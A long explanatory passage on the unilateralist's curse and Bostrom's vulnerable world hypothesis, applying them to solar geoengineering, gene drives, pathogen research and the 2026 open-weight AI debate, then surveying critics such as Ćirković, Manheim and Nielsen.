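Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, accepted the argument and asked when the curse is worth worrying about. Other institutions often catch the mistakes. A chemist who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should pass it on, because later trials exist to detect them. Markets depend on entrepreneurs who pursue ideas that most people consider worthless. Armstrong concluded that the curse matters most for rare but extreme disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies. Leaded petrol was an early case of poor regulation, since governments in the 1920s had little ability to catch a dangerous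 pollutant.

This restriction answers much of Hornbein's complaint. It doesn't affect ordinary dissent and calls for extra caution only where a mistake could be enormous and nobody later in the process could stop it. Armstrong and Hornbein still disagree about those cases, because Hornbein thinks arguments about specific harms are enough. But with a new technology, people may not yet know its specific harms.

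### Solar geoengineering

Aircraft could cool the planet by spraying sulphur compounds into the upper atmosphere, where they would form particles that reflect sunlight. Bostrom and colleagues imagine that any of twenty countries could do this. Nineteen decide against it, and the twentieth goes ahead because it expects the benefits to exceed the costs. In their model, if the true value of spraying were −1, the chance that at least one country would go ahead would be 97%.

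Economists had already been discussing the danger. Weitzman (2015), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, credits Thomas Schelling with pointing out in 1996 that cheap geoengineering reverses the usual climate problem. Cutting emissions is expensive, so countries are tempted to leave it to others, and the world cuts too little. Weitzman cited a rough cost for geoengineering of $8 billion a year, so low that the country wanting the most cooling could impose it on everyone else. He called this the "free-driver" problem. He had circulated the analysis as a working paper (Weitzman 2012) shortly before the 2013 draft on the curse.

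The two analyses predict the same result for different reasons. In the unilateralist's curse, the country that acts is mistaken about what is good for the world, while Weitzman's free driver may be right about its own needs. Bangladesh, facing floods from rising seas, might benefit from cooling that disrupts the weather elsewhere, and sharing more data would not change its decision.

Weitzman therefore proposed requiring a supermajority vote for more cooling. The size of the majority depends on how much worse it is to cool too much than too little. Suppose a unit of excess cooling does a country three times as much harm as a missing unit. Adding one more unit then does more good than harm only if over three quarters of countries want it. In the curse model, a simple majority works because the two kinds of mistake are equally bad.

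More recent work casts doubt on the figure of twenty capable countries. In *Who Could Deploy Stratospheric Aerosol Injection?*, Horton, Smith and Keith (2025) considered a programme to cool the planet by 1°C by mid-century. It would take a hundred or more specialised aircraft of a kind that doesn't exist yet, and they found that only about ten countries could build such a fleet. Of these, only the United States and China are powerful enough to continue the programme against strong opposition.

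In the curse model, reducing the number of agents from twenty to ten would lower the chance of a harmful deployment from 97% to 82%, and reducing it to two would lower it to 29%. Two governments can also talk to each other more easily than twenty can. But Horton and colleagues could not say whether either superpower could stop the other, and they warned that a dispute between the two could be very dangerous. Their analysis also leaves out smaller and regional programmes, which more countries might be able to run.

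Other writers still take the danger of a lone deployment seriously. The Regulatory Review's *It Only Takes One* (2025) reports that Craig Martin, a law professor, and Scott Moore of the University of Pennsylvania do not dismiss the opening scenario of Kim Stanley Robinson's novel *The Ministry for the Future*, in which India starts spraying after a heatwave kills 20 million people. SRM360, a website about solar geoengineering, notes, however, that powerful countries would face constraints that make acting alone less attractive. The scenario in the novel is also closer to Weitzman's problem than to the curse, because India acts out of desperate need. Geoengineering is therefore a weaker example of the curse than its place in the article's introduction suggests.

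### Gene drives and dangerous pathogens

A gene drive causes nearly all of an organism's offspring to inherit an altered gene, instead of the usual half, so the gene can spread through a wild population. Such a gene might, for example, make mosquitoes unable to carry malaria. Bostrom and colleagues pointed out that someone acting alone could release an altered organism or publish how to make one, and that scientists disagree about the risks and benefits of both.

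The curse fits gene drives fairly well because a small release could affect several countries and be hard to undo. Biologists have proposed correcting a faulty drive with a second one that overwrites it. But if people disagree about whether the first drive was faulty, they could end up in what Bostrom and colleagues call a "costly tug-o-war". Countries' interests also differ, since a country where malaria kills many children has more to gain from a release than a neighbour without the disease.

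Pathogen research comes closer to the pure model because colleagues with the same aims often disagree about whether to publish. The 2016 article opens with an imaginary team that accidentally creates an airborne form of HIV. Most of the scientists consider publication too risky, but one mentions the discovery at a conference.

Two decisions illustrate the remedies, though both predate the concept and so are not applications of it. In 1974, the biologists who called for a pause in recombinant DNA research held off until a conference could agree on guidelines. In 2003, a group of scientific journals agreed to screen papers for information that was especially open to misuse, and this procedure was later used in the H5N1 dispute. The journals' agreement had a weakness, because authors could take a rejected paper elsewhere. Unless nearly every journal joins such an agreement, the most permissive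 editor determines whether a paper is published.

Armstrong used experiments that make influenza more transmissible as an example of an extreme risk that ordinary safeguards may miss. The researchers who ran the experiments relied on internal reviews and on reviewers with priorities close to their own. Under the model, this is a poor safeguard because people with similar priorities probably share many of the same errors, so their approval adds little evidence. Lewis et al. recommended that scientists informally consult a few trusted colleagues about information hazards, but this has the same limitation.

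### Open-weight AI

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download. The developer cannot recall it after release, and users can weaken its safeguards with further training. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) observed that if one company considers a model too dangerous to release this way, another can publish it with minimal evaluation. They recommended a tiered system in which developers must demonstrate that more capable models are safe before releasing them openly.

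An early example came in 2019, when Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published their copy of GPT-2, making it largely irrelevant that OpenAI and Connor Leahy had held theirs back. Publishing it may well have been right, since no serious misuse came to light, but under the curse model somebody will probably publish whether or not it is right to.

The argument became much more public in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American systems. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model's release prompted an industry campaign against restrictions. The resulting open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), is dated 24 July. It had 235 corporate signatories by early August, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026).

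The signatories concede that a developer loses control of the weights on release and that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse". They still argue against prohibition, because attackers already use advanced AI and defenders need models of comparable ability. They also argue that open release lets many teams look for flaws and fix them. Closed models can fail or suffer breaches too, and relying on a few of them means that one failure could do great damage.

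In the model's terms, the letter is about whether V* is positive. If releases do more good than harm, it helps that any developer can make one, because good releases will then almost certainly happen. But even if most releases do more good than harm, releases of a few very capable models might not, and the curse concerns those few. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That approach works for products that a company can withdraw, but an open-weight model can't be taken back once there is evidence of harm.

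Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). In a reply that Anthropic published on 27 July, its chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models, and called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He thought that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do little for safety, since those businesses are unlikely to be planning attacks.

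Amodei instead proposed mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He doubted the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers, and his main worry was biology. A capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while even a very fast defence would take years. Testing would show which models pose such a risk.

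This proposal combines two of the remedies for the curse. Tests would replace each developer's private guess with evidence that others can examine, and making them mandatory would take the decision away from the most optimistic developer. Amodei added that testing would have to be global and include China. National rules fall short because, as Bostrom and colleagues had explained, when countries set their own, the country with the most favourable view of a technology decides for all. For example, American testing rules alone would not have bound the developer of Kimi K3.

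Neither side fits the model's assumption that everyone cares only about the common good. Many signatories sell chips, cloud services or software that become more valuable when good models are free, while Anthropic sells access to closed models. Commercial interest doesn't fully explain the split, though, since Google and OpenAI also sell closed models but signed the letter.

On 28 July, 1,324 employees of leading AI companies, including Amodei, published a separate letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Bostrom and colleagues similarly recommend creating a procedure for making decisions together where none exists. But the employees' letter concerns how fast companies build AI, and would not by itself stop anyone from releasing a finished model.

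### Borrowing the phrase and reversing the idea

None of the decisions described above can be traced to the 2016 article. Weitzman developed his analysis separately, and the arguments about open-weight models rest on irreversibility, competition and the balance between attack and defence, which people can weigh without knowing about the curse. The best evidence of practical influence comes from Hornbein, who wrote that LessWrong users sometimes invoked the curse to dissuade others from taking risks. The concept may therefore have affected decisions there, but that community is close to the one that produced it.

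Other writers have used the phrase without the model. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, October 2026), a paper on international relations, uses it for the danger that the least cautious developer of advanced AI determines the outcome for everyone. The paper does not cite the 2016 article or use its mathematics, and its warning would lose little without the phrase.

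Rendall and colleagues also reverse the idea, describing how one country acting alone could make others safer. The alignment problem is the difficulty of making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend. If one country solves it and shares the solution, other countries are likely to adopt it, because no government wants to lose control of its own AI. Governments also have a reason to share, since a rival's loss of control could endanger everyone. Rendall and colleagues compare this with the Cold War, when the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

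Having more agents helps here. If five countries each had an independent 20% chance of solving the problem, there would be a 67% chance that at least one would succeed. But if the solution also made AI more useful for military purposes, a government might keep it to itself. A mistaken solution would be worse, because the country most confident in a faulty method would probably be the first to announce it and rely on it, and the curse would apply again.

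## What does the vulnerable world hypothesis claim?

The vulnerable world hypothesis claims that some future technology could devastate civilisation by default. This worry about invention is related to the unilateralist's curse, which gets worse as more people become able to act alone. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom's 2019 article in *Global Policy*, classifies the ways this devastation could happen and considers what could protect against all of them. The answer includes more surveillance than any state has ever practised, although Bostrom stopped short of recommending it.

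### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from a giant urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that "invariably or by default destroys the civilization that invents it". Nobody has drawn one yet, which he attributes to luck, because people rarely check whether a technology is dangerous before they invent it and cannot uninvent it afterwards.

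Bostrom's main thought experiment, "easy nukes", starts from real history. Leo Szilard had the idea of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933. Building a bomb turned out to require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough to build one.

Szilard would have wanted to keep the discovery secret, but he could hardly have persuaded other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If he and Albert Einstein had convinced President Roosevelt to ban nuclear physics outside guarded laboratories, physicists shut out of their field would have guessed at the reason, and some would have boasted of working it out. An opponent of the ban might have published the secret on principle, which Bostrom notes is a case of the unilateralist's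 curse. Spies would have carried the secret abroad, and foreign scientists would have made the discovery themselves.

The government could instead seize batteries and ban glassmaking, but it could not eliminate metal, and pieces of glass would lie around for a long time. In the version Bostrom calls optimistic, attackers destroy many cities, the survivors give up glass and electricity, and the authorities execute on the spot anyone who possesses forbidden materials. In the pessimistic version, factions fight nuclear civil wars until nobody can assemble a bomb, but the danger would return as soon as people relearned how to make glass and generate electricity. In the real world, only the physics of fission prevented all this, since no policy of the 1930s would have done so.

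### The exact hypothesis

Stated formally, the hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that "make the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilisation "sufficiently exits the semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom counts scientific ideas, ideologies and ways of organising people as technology, so a black ball need not be a machine.

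The semi-anarchic default condition is his name for a world order like the present one, with three features:

- Limited preventive policing: states cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to make it virtually impossible for an individual or small group to break the law, even in ways that more than 99% of the population strongly oppose.
- Limited global governance: no reliable mechanism solves coordination problems between states, particularly when vital security interests are at stake.
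- Diverse motives: many people and states pursue money, power or convenience, and a few people, "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at high cost to themselves.

Scholars of international relations use "anarchy" for the absence of a government above states. Bostrom's term also covers disorder within states. Even well-run states fail to prevent some murders, and society can bear that failure only because one murderer usually kills few people.

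"Devastation" means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than 50% in global GDP that lasts over a decade. With eight billion people alive, 15% is 1.2 billion. A 15% loss is more than double the combined toll of the two world wars and the Spanish flu as a share of population. In the Great Depression, world GDP fell by an estimated 15% or less and mostly recovered within a few years. The death threshold lies between the 10% and 25% that other scholars have used to define a global catastrophe. Humanity could recover from such an event, so the formal hypothesis is weaker than the image of a civilisation-destroying ball suggests.

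Bostrom also defined a version about existential risk, in which the default outcome at some level of technology is an existential catastrophe. He set it aside because he wanted to know when the danger would outweigh reasonable objections to surveillance and world government, and he thought a danger well short of extinction would do so. He supposed that even people who deeply distrust government surveillance would want much more of it if nothing else could prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. Someone can therefore accept the main hypothesis and still doubt that technology will end the human race.

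The hypothesis does not imply that civilisation is doomed. Someone could invent an affordable defence that removes the vulnerability. Until then, society can protect itself by changing the conditions that make the technology so dangerous.

### Four types of vulnerability

| Type | Bostrom's example | Who causes the devastation | Why it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Easy nukes | Individuals or small groups with destructive aims | So many people have the means that some will use them |
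| Type-2a | Safe first strike | A few powerful actors, usually states | They have strong incentives to attack |
| Type-2b | Worse global warming | A great many ordinary people | Each gains from an act that does slight harm |
| Type-0 | Surprising strangelets | Responsible people who intend no harm | They overlook a hidden risk |

Whether a technology creates a Type-1 vulnerability depends on how easy it is to use and how much damage each use does. Bostrom thinks most cities might well survive in a world where five semi-skilled people could build one small nuclear bomb in a year. But he expects that civilisation would probably fall within a few years if the same effort could produce a pathogen that killed billions after a single release. Al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo both sought nuclear and biological weapons, which shows that some groups have been willing to try.

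If each attack destroys only one city, devastating civilization takes hundreds of attackers, but they do not have to cooperate or know of one another. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to the apocalyptic residual and would not be deterred by punishment. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people.

A calculation that is not in Bostrom's article shows how tiny individual risks add up. Suppose that a million people could each cause a catastrophe alone, and that each has an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of trying and succeeding. The chance that nobody does so in a given year is (1 − 1/1,000,000)^1,000,000, or about 37%, so the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. Over five years, it is more than 99%. Halving the number of capable people would lower the yearly chance to 39%, but the five-year chance would still be 92%.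 Lowering the yearly chance to 1% would require reducing the number to about 10,000. These inputs are invented, so the calculation illustrates the mechanism but does not estimate the actual risk.

Type-2 vulnerabilities do not require anyone with unusual motives. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union each expected retaliation if they attacked, because missile submarines would survive a first strike. Bostrom imagines a Cold War in which submarines were easy to track, missile launches were hard to detect, and nuclear weapons were so fragile that one explosion would destroy others over a wide area. The side that struck first might then have escaped almost unharmed, and each could have attacked for fear that the other was about to. In *How vulnerable is the world?*, a shorter account for the magazine *Aeon* in 2021, Bostrom and van der Merwe added that easily hidden weapons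 would make matters worse, because neither side could verify a disarmament agreement.

Parts of this scenario may have been real. Bostrom quotes a former commander of the US Pacific Fleet who recalled a period when the United States knew exactly where Soviet submarines were.

In the "worse global warming" scenario, greenhouse gases heat the planet by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C, fossil fuels are more plentiful, and clean energy is harder to develop. Drivers and electricity users would together devastate civilisation, though none of them could do so alone. Bostrom conceded that civilisation could probably never have arisen on a planet with such a sensitive climate, so he suggested a variant closer to reality, in which industry had found far more uses for chlorofluorocarbons, which are potent greenhouse gases and also endanger the ozone layer.

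### Accident or coordination failure?

Type-0 covers only some accidents. In 1954, American scientists expected a thermonuclear test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about 6 megatons of TNT. They had assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would not contribute to the reaction, but it did, and the explosion reached 15 megatons. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Bostrom considers it lucky that scientists made their mistake in this calculation and not in the earlier one about whether a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, an alternative history he calls "Castle Bravissimo".

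That disaster might have come from rivalry as much as error. Suppose the Manhattan Project's physicists had found a 1% chance of igniting the atmosphere and had needed ten more years to settle the question. They would presumably have wanted everyone to wait, but they might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Hitler would get the bomb first. If the atmosphere had then ignited, the cause would have been a failure to coordinate, which makes the vulnerability Type-2a.

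Bostrom tells the two apart by asking whether the people in charge would still have used the technology if they had been adequately coordinated. A disaster is Type-0 if they would have used it anyway because they mistakenly believed the benefits outweighed the harms. His clearer example is a physics experiment that starts a self-sustaining process that converts the Earth into "strange matter". Physicists have put the chance of this at practically zero, but their analysis could contain a hidden flaw, as the Castle Bravo calculations did. Even here, he admits, competition for national prestige might lead governments to fund more of these experiments than the public would want.

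By the same test, he classed a race to build superintelligent AI as a possible Type-2a vulnerability. A leading developer might have to choose between launching an unsafe system and losing the lead to someone willing to take greater risks.

### Why only two responses protect in general

Each condition in the hypothesis suggests a way to escape the vulnerability. Society could restrict technological development, change people's motives, police individuals far more effectively or govern relations between states. Bostrom argues that the first two can help only in particular cases.

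Stopping technological development altogether would mean ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere. Bostrom considers this unrealistic and so harmful that it would itself be an existential catastrophe, since he counts permanent stagnation as one. He thinks it makes more sense to give up a few dangerous lines of research, such as the use of lasers to enrich uranium, which could make bomb material easier to produce and nuclear power only slightly cheaper. He also favours developing protective technologies before dangerous ones, but this mostly delays the danger and cannot solve the problem if destruction remains easier than defence.

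Changing people's motives would do little against Type-1 vulnerabilities. Bostrom guessed that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce the risk from them by only 5% or 10%. A new weapon might let one person kill a million people, ten million, or everyone alive, and he treats each power of ten as about equally likely. Halving the number of attackers prevents devastation only if the full number would be enough to devastate civilisation and half would not. On a logarithmic scale, a factor of two covers 7.5% of a range of four powers of ten, which fits his guess.

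Ordinary selfishness is also hard to reduce by enough. Bostrom considers an action that would save people some fraction of their yearly income but devastate civilisation if half the world's population took it. He suspects that a saving of less than 1% would tempt that many. If people became altruistic enough to resist 1% but not 2%, the change would prevent disaster only if the saving fell between those figures. He sees more promise in changing the attitudes of states, because a Type-2a vulnerability may involve only two or three of them. The possibility of a safe first strike would be much less alarming if the rivals felt about each other as Finland and Sweden do.

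Bostrom found similar gaps in narrower measures. Keeping a discovery secret doesn't prevent other scientists from making it again. Restricting materials fails when they are already widely available, and the threat of punishment does not stop people who are willing to die. One developer's caution achieves little if less cautious developers follow.

That leaves preventive policing and global governance, which work against different types:

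- If police could reliably intercept anyone preparing an attack, they could contain many Type-1 vulnerabilities.
- Policing would not stop a state from launching a first strike, and stronger control at home might even make wars worse. An authority above states could ban the weapons and inspect for them.
- The same authority could make every country cut its emissions in "worse global warming". Extreme surveillance would be unnecessary there, because the gases build up slowly and a few evaders would do little harm.

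Some dangers require both preventive policing and global governance. If one person anywhere could start a pandemic that killed billions, a single country that refused to monitor its citizens would endanger the whole world, even if it refused in order to protect their constitutional right to privacy.

Bostrom concludes that the two capacities together could stabilise "most vulnerabilities". Type-0 is the clearest exception. Its definition is the only one of the four that does not mention the semi-anarchic default condition, because well-coordinated people would make the same mistake. Global governance would prevent such an accident only if it also led to better or more cautious decisions.

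Effective global governance, for Bostrom and van der Merwe, could be a world government, a sufficiently powerful dominant state, or a very robust system of cooperation, and they do not choose between these. The 2019 article does not set a demanding standard of legitimacy. Under the hypothesis, it would be enough if one superpower could impose a solution on everyone else in an emergency.

### The "freedom tag"

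Bostrom described a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what very intensive policing might involve. Everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in several directions. The tag continuously uploads encrypted video and sound, which AI software analyses for suspicious activity. If the software detects any, a "freedom officer" at a "patriot monitoring station" watches the feed and may question the wearer, ask for a better view, or send a police unit or a drone. People may take the tag off only in places with enough sensors of their own. The system blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigation needs them, while AI and human supervisors watch the officers for abuse. Bostrom chose the Orwellian names to remind readers of the other uses such a system could have.

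Bostrom calculated that if monitoring one person came to cost about $140 a year, monitoring everyone would take less than 1% of world GDP. For the 7.7 billion people alive in 2019, the total would be about $1.1 trillion a year. That is below 1% of world output after adjusting for price differences between countries, and slightly above 1% at market exchange rates. Bostrom thought the system would plausibly save money overall, since it could nearly eliminate many forms of crime and reduce spending on police, courts and prisons. These savings depend on the system working as intended.

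Bostrom acknowledged that surveillance and global governance carry serious dangers. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on every part of life. People who believed that everything they said was recorded might become blandly conventional. Global governance would remove useful competition between states and create a single point of failure. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, the regime might never permit the experiments that could reveal a better way to live.

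Governments might therefore prefer to wait until a specific threat appears, but Bostrom doubts they would have time. Both sides in the Cold War accepted that nuclear war was a real danger, yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament. A surveillance system would take years to build, whereas a blogger might need only days to explain how anyone could turn a newly published biological technique into a weapon.

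One compromise would be to build the system in advance and leave most of its powers unused. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" and admits that it is risky even if nobody intends to use those powers. He suggests designing the system so that it runs only with the permission of several independent parties and reveals only the information each decision requires. He sees no fundamental technical barrier to this but leaves open how likely it is to succeed in practice. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might lower the risk of totalitarianism by preventing a worse one begun in a panic.

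### What Bostrom asserts and what he leaves open

Bostrom calls it "an open question" whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks the evidence makes it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He claims that general protection against black balls would require much stronger preventive policing and global governance. If so, the possibility of a black ball is a reason to favour both, and he considers the strength of that reason roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

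Other reasons could outweigh it. In the article, Bostrom said little about how difficult these changes would be and even less about their drawbacks, which he thought readers already knew. He warned readers not to infer from this that the objections are weak, and wrote that his ideas needed further analysis before they could support "any definitive policy implications". Bostrom and van der Merwe also did not judge whether the reasons for the changes outweigh the reasons against them.

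Bostrom suggests starting with modest measures, mostly in biology. Governments could require background checks in certain laboratories, keep better track of dangerous materials and strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. A few closely monitored companies could supply synthetic DNA, instead of letting anyone buy a machine to make it. He expects such steps to cover only some scenarios, perhaps only for a while. He adds that people with influence over policing or global governance as a whole should bear in mind that fundamental change in those areas may be the only general protection. He gives no final verdict, but his argument tends to support such change.

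### Russell, Sagan and other precursors

The EA Forum's reference entry *Vulnerable world hypothesis* notes that earlier writers had suggested versions of the idea without defining them precisely. Its main example is a speech by Bertrand Russell to the House of Lords on 28 November 1945, less than four months after the bombing of Hiroshima. Russell asked whether a scientific society could continue to exist or must "inevitably bring itself to destruction" (Hansard, 1945). He predicted that atomic bombs would quickly become cheaper and more destructive. He argued that bans existing only on paper would be useless because a country preparing for war would lose more by obeying than by cheating. He wanted sole control of atomic energy to go to an international body strong enough to fight a great power.

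Russell's argument closely resembles Bostrom's case for global governance. But Russell feared war between states and did not discuss individuals who might build their own bombs, so he did not need the half of Bostrom's argument that concerns policing.

Two other speakers in the debate discussed ideas that also appear in Bostrom's later article. Lord Cherwell recalled trying to dispel the idea that a laboratory accident might set off the whole surface of the Earth, which would have been a Type-0 disaster. Viscount Maugham thought it impossible to guard against every future invention and wanted to deal only with known dangers, whereas Bostrom seeks general protection.

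The astronomer Carl Sagan described the idea more generally in his 1994 book *Pale Blue Dot*. He imagined many planets on which intelligent beings discover science and suddenly acquire the power to alter their worlds. Some limit their own actions and survive this "time of perils", while others perish. Sagan did not specify what those limits would be or who would enforce them. Bostrom's article cites neither Sagan's book nor Russell's speech, and the resemblance alone does not show that he drew on them.

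## How did scholars and policymakers receive the vulnerable world hypothesis?

Most of the writers who replied in detail to Bostrom's article share his worry about catastrophe but disagree with him about where the danger comes from and whether surveillance is the right protection.

Citation lists make the debate look larger than it is. In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, a comment for the same journal, the astronomer Milan Ćirković names four works as having already discussed the policy proposals critically. Two of them, by Nathan Sears and by Tom Hobson and Olaf Corry, belong to a separate dispute about "existential security". A third, Liedo and Rueda's *In Defense of Posthuman Vulnerability* (2021), hardly discusses the proposals. Liedo and Rueda ask whether people can value human vulnerability and still want to enhance human beings through technology. They mention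 the hypothesis, without criticizing it, in a footnote about matters they leave aside.

### Can anyone find the black balls in advance?

Ćirković, who edited *Global Catastrophic Risks* with Bostrom, objects to comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. If inventions arrive at random, society can only wait for a dangerous one and then try to control who uses it. He thinks technology has a structure that experts can learn, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, where each invention depends on earlier ones. With a map of that structure, people could see which branches are dangerous and avoid exploring them.

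Such a map would not need to be complete. Ćirković compares it to the knowledge of a good car mechanic, who knows what each group of parts does and which groups tend to fail, but can't recite every part's specification. Forecasters already have some of the tools, including a method that scores technologies against several conflicting criteria, allows for imprecise scores and combines them into a ranking.

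The disagreement with Bostrom is smaller than it first appears, because his article also drops the purely random urn at one point, imagining balls whose texture gives a clue to their colour and elastic bands that connect some balls to others. The main question is how far ahead anyone can foresee new technologies. Ćirković admits that a technology nobody has predicted probably has only weak links to existing knowledge, so the map would be least reliable where people most needed it. He answers that experts have often been wrong about what is impossible. Auguste Comte, for example, thought nobody would ever learn what distant stars are made of. But Ćirković concedes that such examples don't show that the mapping can succeed.

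A good map could also help an attacker. The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) recounts in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* that Ted Taylor, a leading American designer of nuclear weapons, told the writer John McPhee there was a very simple way to make a crude bomb, but refused to describe it. Another physicist, Peter Zimmerman, read this and worked out a design. A public map of dangerous branches would give similar hints about many technologies at once, and somebody would still have to stop people from acting on them.

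### Where would the attackers come from?

Bostrom says little about who belongs to the "apocalyptic residual", the few people willing to destroy civilisation. Ćirković proposes that totalitarianism produces many of them. He calls this the "Ye Wenjie effect", after a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*. Ye, an astrophysicist, sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. She comes to despise humanity and invites aliens to invade Earth.

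If Ćirković is right, surveillance could increase the danger it is meant to contain. Heavier policing would push societies towards totalitarianism. That would radicalise more people, which would seem to justify even heavier policing. He recommends resisting totalitarian movements and deradicalising the people they have damaged.

Ćirković's main illustration comes from a novel, and he calls for research into how deradicalisation would work. Even in the novel, Ye's chief ally is an American billionaire radicalised by ecological ideas. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that sought biological weapons, arose in democratic Japan, although Ćirković could perhaps count it as totalitarian, because he applies the term to ideologies as well as regimes.

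If Bostrom is right that halving the number of would-be destroyers (the "apocalyptic residual") would barely reduce the risk from individual attackers, deradicalisation would achieve little. But the same reasoning weakens the warning about surveillance, since a police state that doubled their number would add little to the risk.

In *On the vulnerable world hypothesis*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Brewer (2022) separates attackers by motive. Terrorists who want something may accept a compromise. Groups that want destruction for its own sake will not, but she expects them to be much rarer and therefore less competent and less well connected. This is reassuring as long as mass destruction takes organisation and skill, but it takes neither in Bostrom's "easy nukes" scenario.

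### Collapse without a black ball

Manheim argues in *The Fragile World Hypothesis* that safe and useful inventions could accumulate until they bring down civilisation. He hypothesises that if technological development continues indefinitely, systems will become so fragile that a shock big enough to cause complete collapse becomes almost certain.

The simplest version of the argument concerns a system that needs every one of its N parts. If part *i* fails independently with probability Fᵢ, the chance that the whole system fails is:

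P = 1 − (1 − F₁)(1 − F₂)…(1 − F_N)

Suppose each part has a 1% chance of failing in a given year. A system with ten parts then has about a 10% chance of failing, and one with a hundred parts has a 63% chance.

Farming shows how the number of parts grows. A farm once needed a family, a blacksmith and some draft animals, and could often borrow from the neighbours when something went wrong. A modern farm may depend on satellite positioning, specialised computer chips and distant servers. When one of these fails, it can fail for many farms on the same day.

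Manheim adds three conditions for a failure of this kind to end in collapse:

- People can no longer return to simpler methods, because workers have forgotten them and factories have scrapped the equipment.
- Failures are rare enough that people go on building well past the point where they could have turned back.
- One failure triggers others, or many systems depend on the same part.

The third condition is already common on a small scale. After the 2011 tsunami in Japan, carmakers discovered that all their suppliers of metallic paint bought pigment from a single factory, which had shut down.

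Markets cannot be relied on to correct the problem either. The worst a company can suffer is going out of business, so it spends less on reliability than the damage to everyone else would justify. Manheim thinks moderate spending may even make things worse, because when failures are rarer, systems have more time to grow complex before anyone notices the danger.

Manheim treats fragility as a fifth type of vulnerability, compatible with Bostrom's four but requiring different remedies. Preventive policing would not help, because fragile systems can fail without anyone intending harm. He wants research funders to favour technologies that make systems more resilient. Effective global governance could still help, since resilience is a public good that companies undersupply.

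Manheim's argument is weakest where it moves from disruption to collapse. A shortage of car paint is far less serious than the end of civilisation, and engineers can build large systems, such as computer networks, that survive the loss of many parts. Manheim accepts this counterexample but replies that designers prepare for the failures they expect. His argument makes such a collapse plausible, but to show that it is inevitable, he would also have to show that people will keep choosing efficiency over resilience even after serious failures.

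### The friendly world hypothesis

Nielsen coined the term "friendly world hypothesis" for a rough opposite of Bostrom's view. It holds that humanity is extremely unlikely to gain capabilities that make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable, even if policing and global governance stay as limited as they are now. He calls it the incumbent position, which many technology enthusiasts accept without argument.

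Both hypotheses could be true, because Bostrom's requires only devastation, which humanity could survive, and Nielsen's rules out only the near-certain extinction of civilisation. A world that suffered terrible disasters but always recovered would satisfy both. Nielsen chose not to define his hypothesis as the strict negation of Bostrom's, and he sees a range of positions between the two.

Nielsen also doubts the hypothesis he named, that the world is friendly. He assumed it was for most of his life, but the science of the past hundred years has made him take the opposite view seriously. People often defend the friendly view by arguing that if some simple process could destroy everything, it would already have happened in nature. Nielsen replies that people who understand a subject can deliberately search for a dangerous arrangement that natural processes would reach only by chance.

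Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sands of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire would be unknown there, because carbon dioxide normally smothers it. But burning magnesium is hot enough to break down carbon dioxide and release more oxygen. Once the inhabitants learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark, any of them could set the sands alight. He has not done the detailed calculations, so the example shows only that a civilisation could be in great danger without suspecting it.

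In a 2018 post about a draft of the paper, the economist Robin Hanson asked for evidence that technology is letting smaller groups do more damage. Many people say it is, but he had yet to see a data series showing this for guns, germs or computer hacking. He also warned that extreme cases make a poor basis for general policy. His first point is a good answer to the claim that the world is steadily becoming more vulnerable. It has less force against Bostrom, whose black ball could be a sudden discovery with no trend leading up to it. For the same reason, past data can hardly support the hypothesis, and Nielsen doubts that any ordinary test could settle it.

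*Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a more optimistic case. It supposes that every dangerous technology has at least one antidote, as cheap vaccines and better protective equipment might be for an engineered germ. If so, having more inventors makes it more likely that the antidote comes first, and faster progress shortens the wait for it if the dangerous technology comes first. With a 5% yearly chance of disaster, for example, a civilisation has a 60% chance of surviving a ten-year wait and a 77% chance of surviving a five-year one.

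This approach works only if a countermeasure exists and there is time to deploy it. Against nuclear weapons that are easy to make, the essay's suggested defences are blast-resistant buildings and more dispersed settlement, which would take decades. Bostrom also noted that destruction may remain easier than defence.

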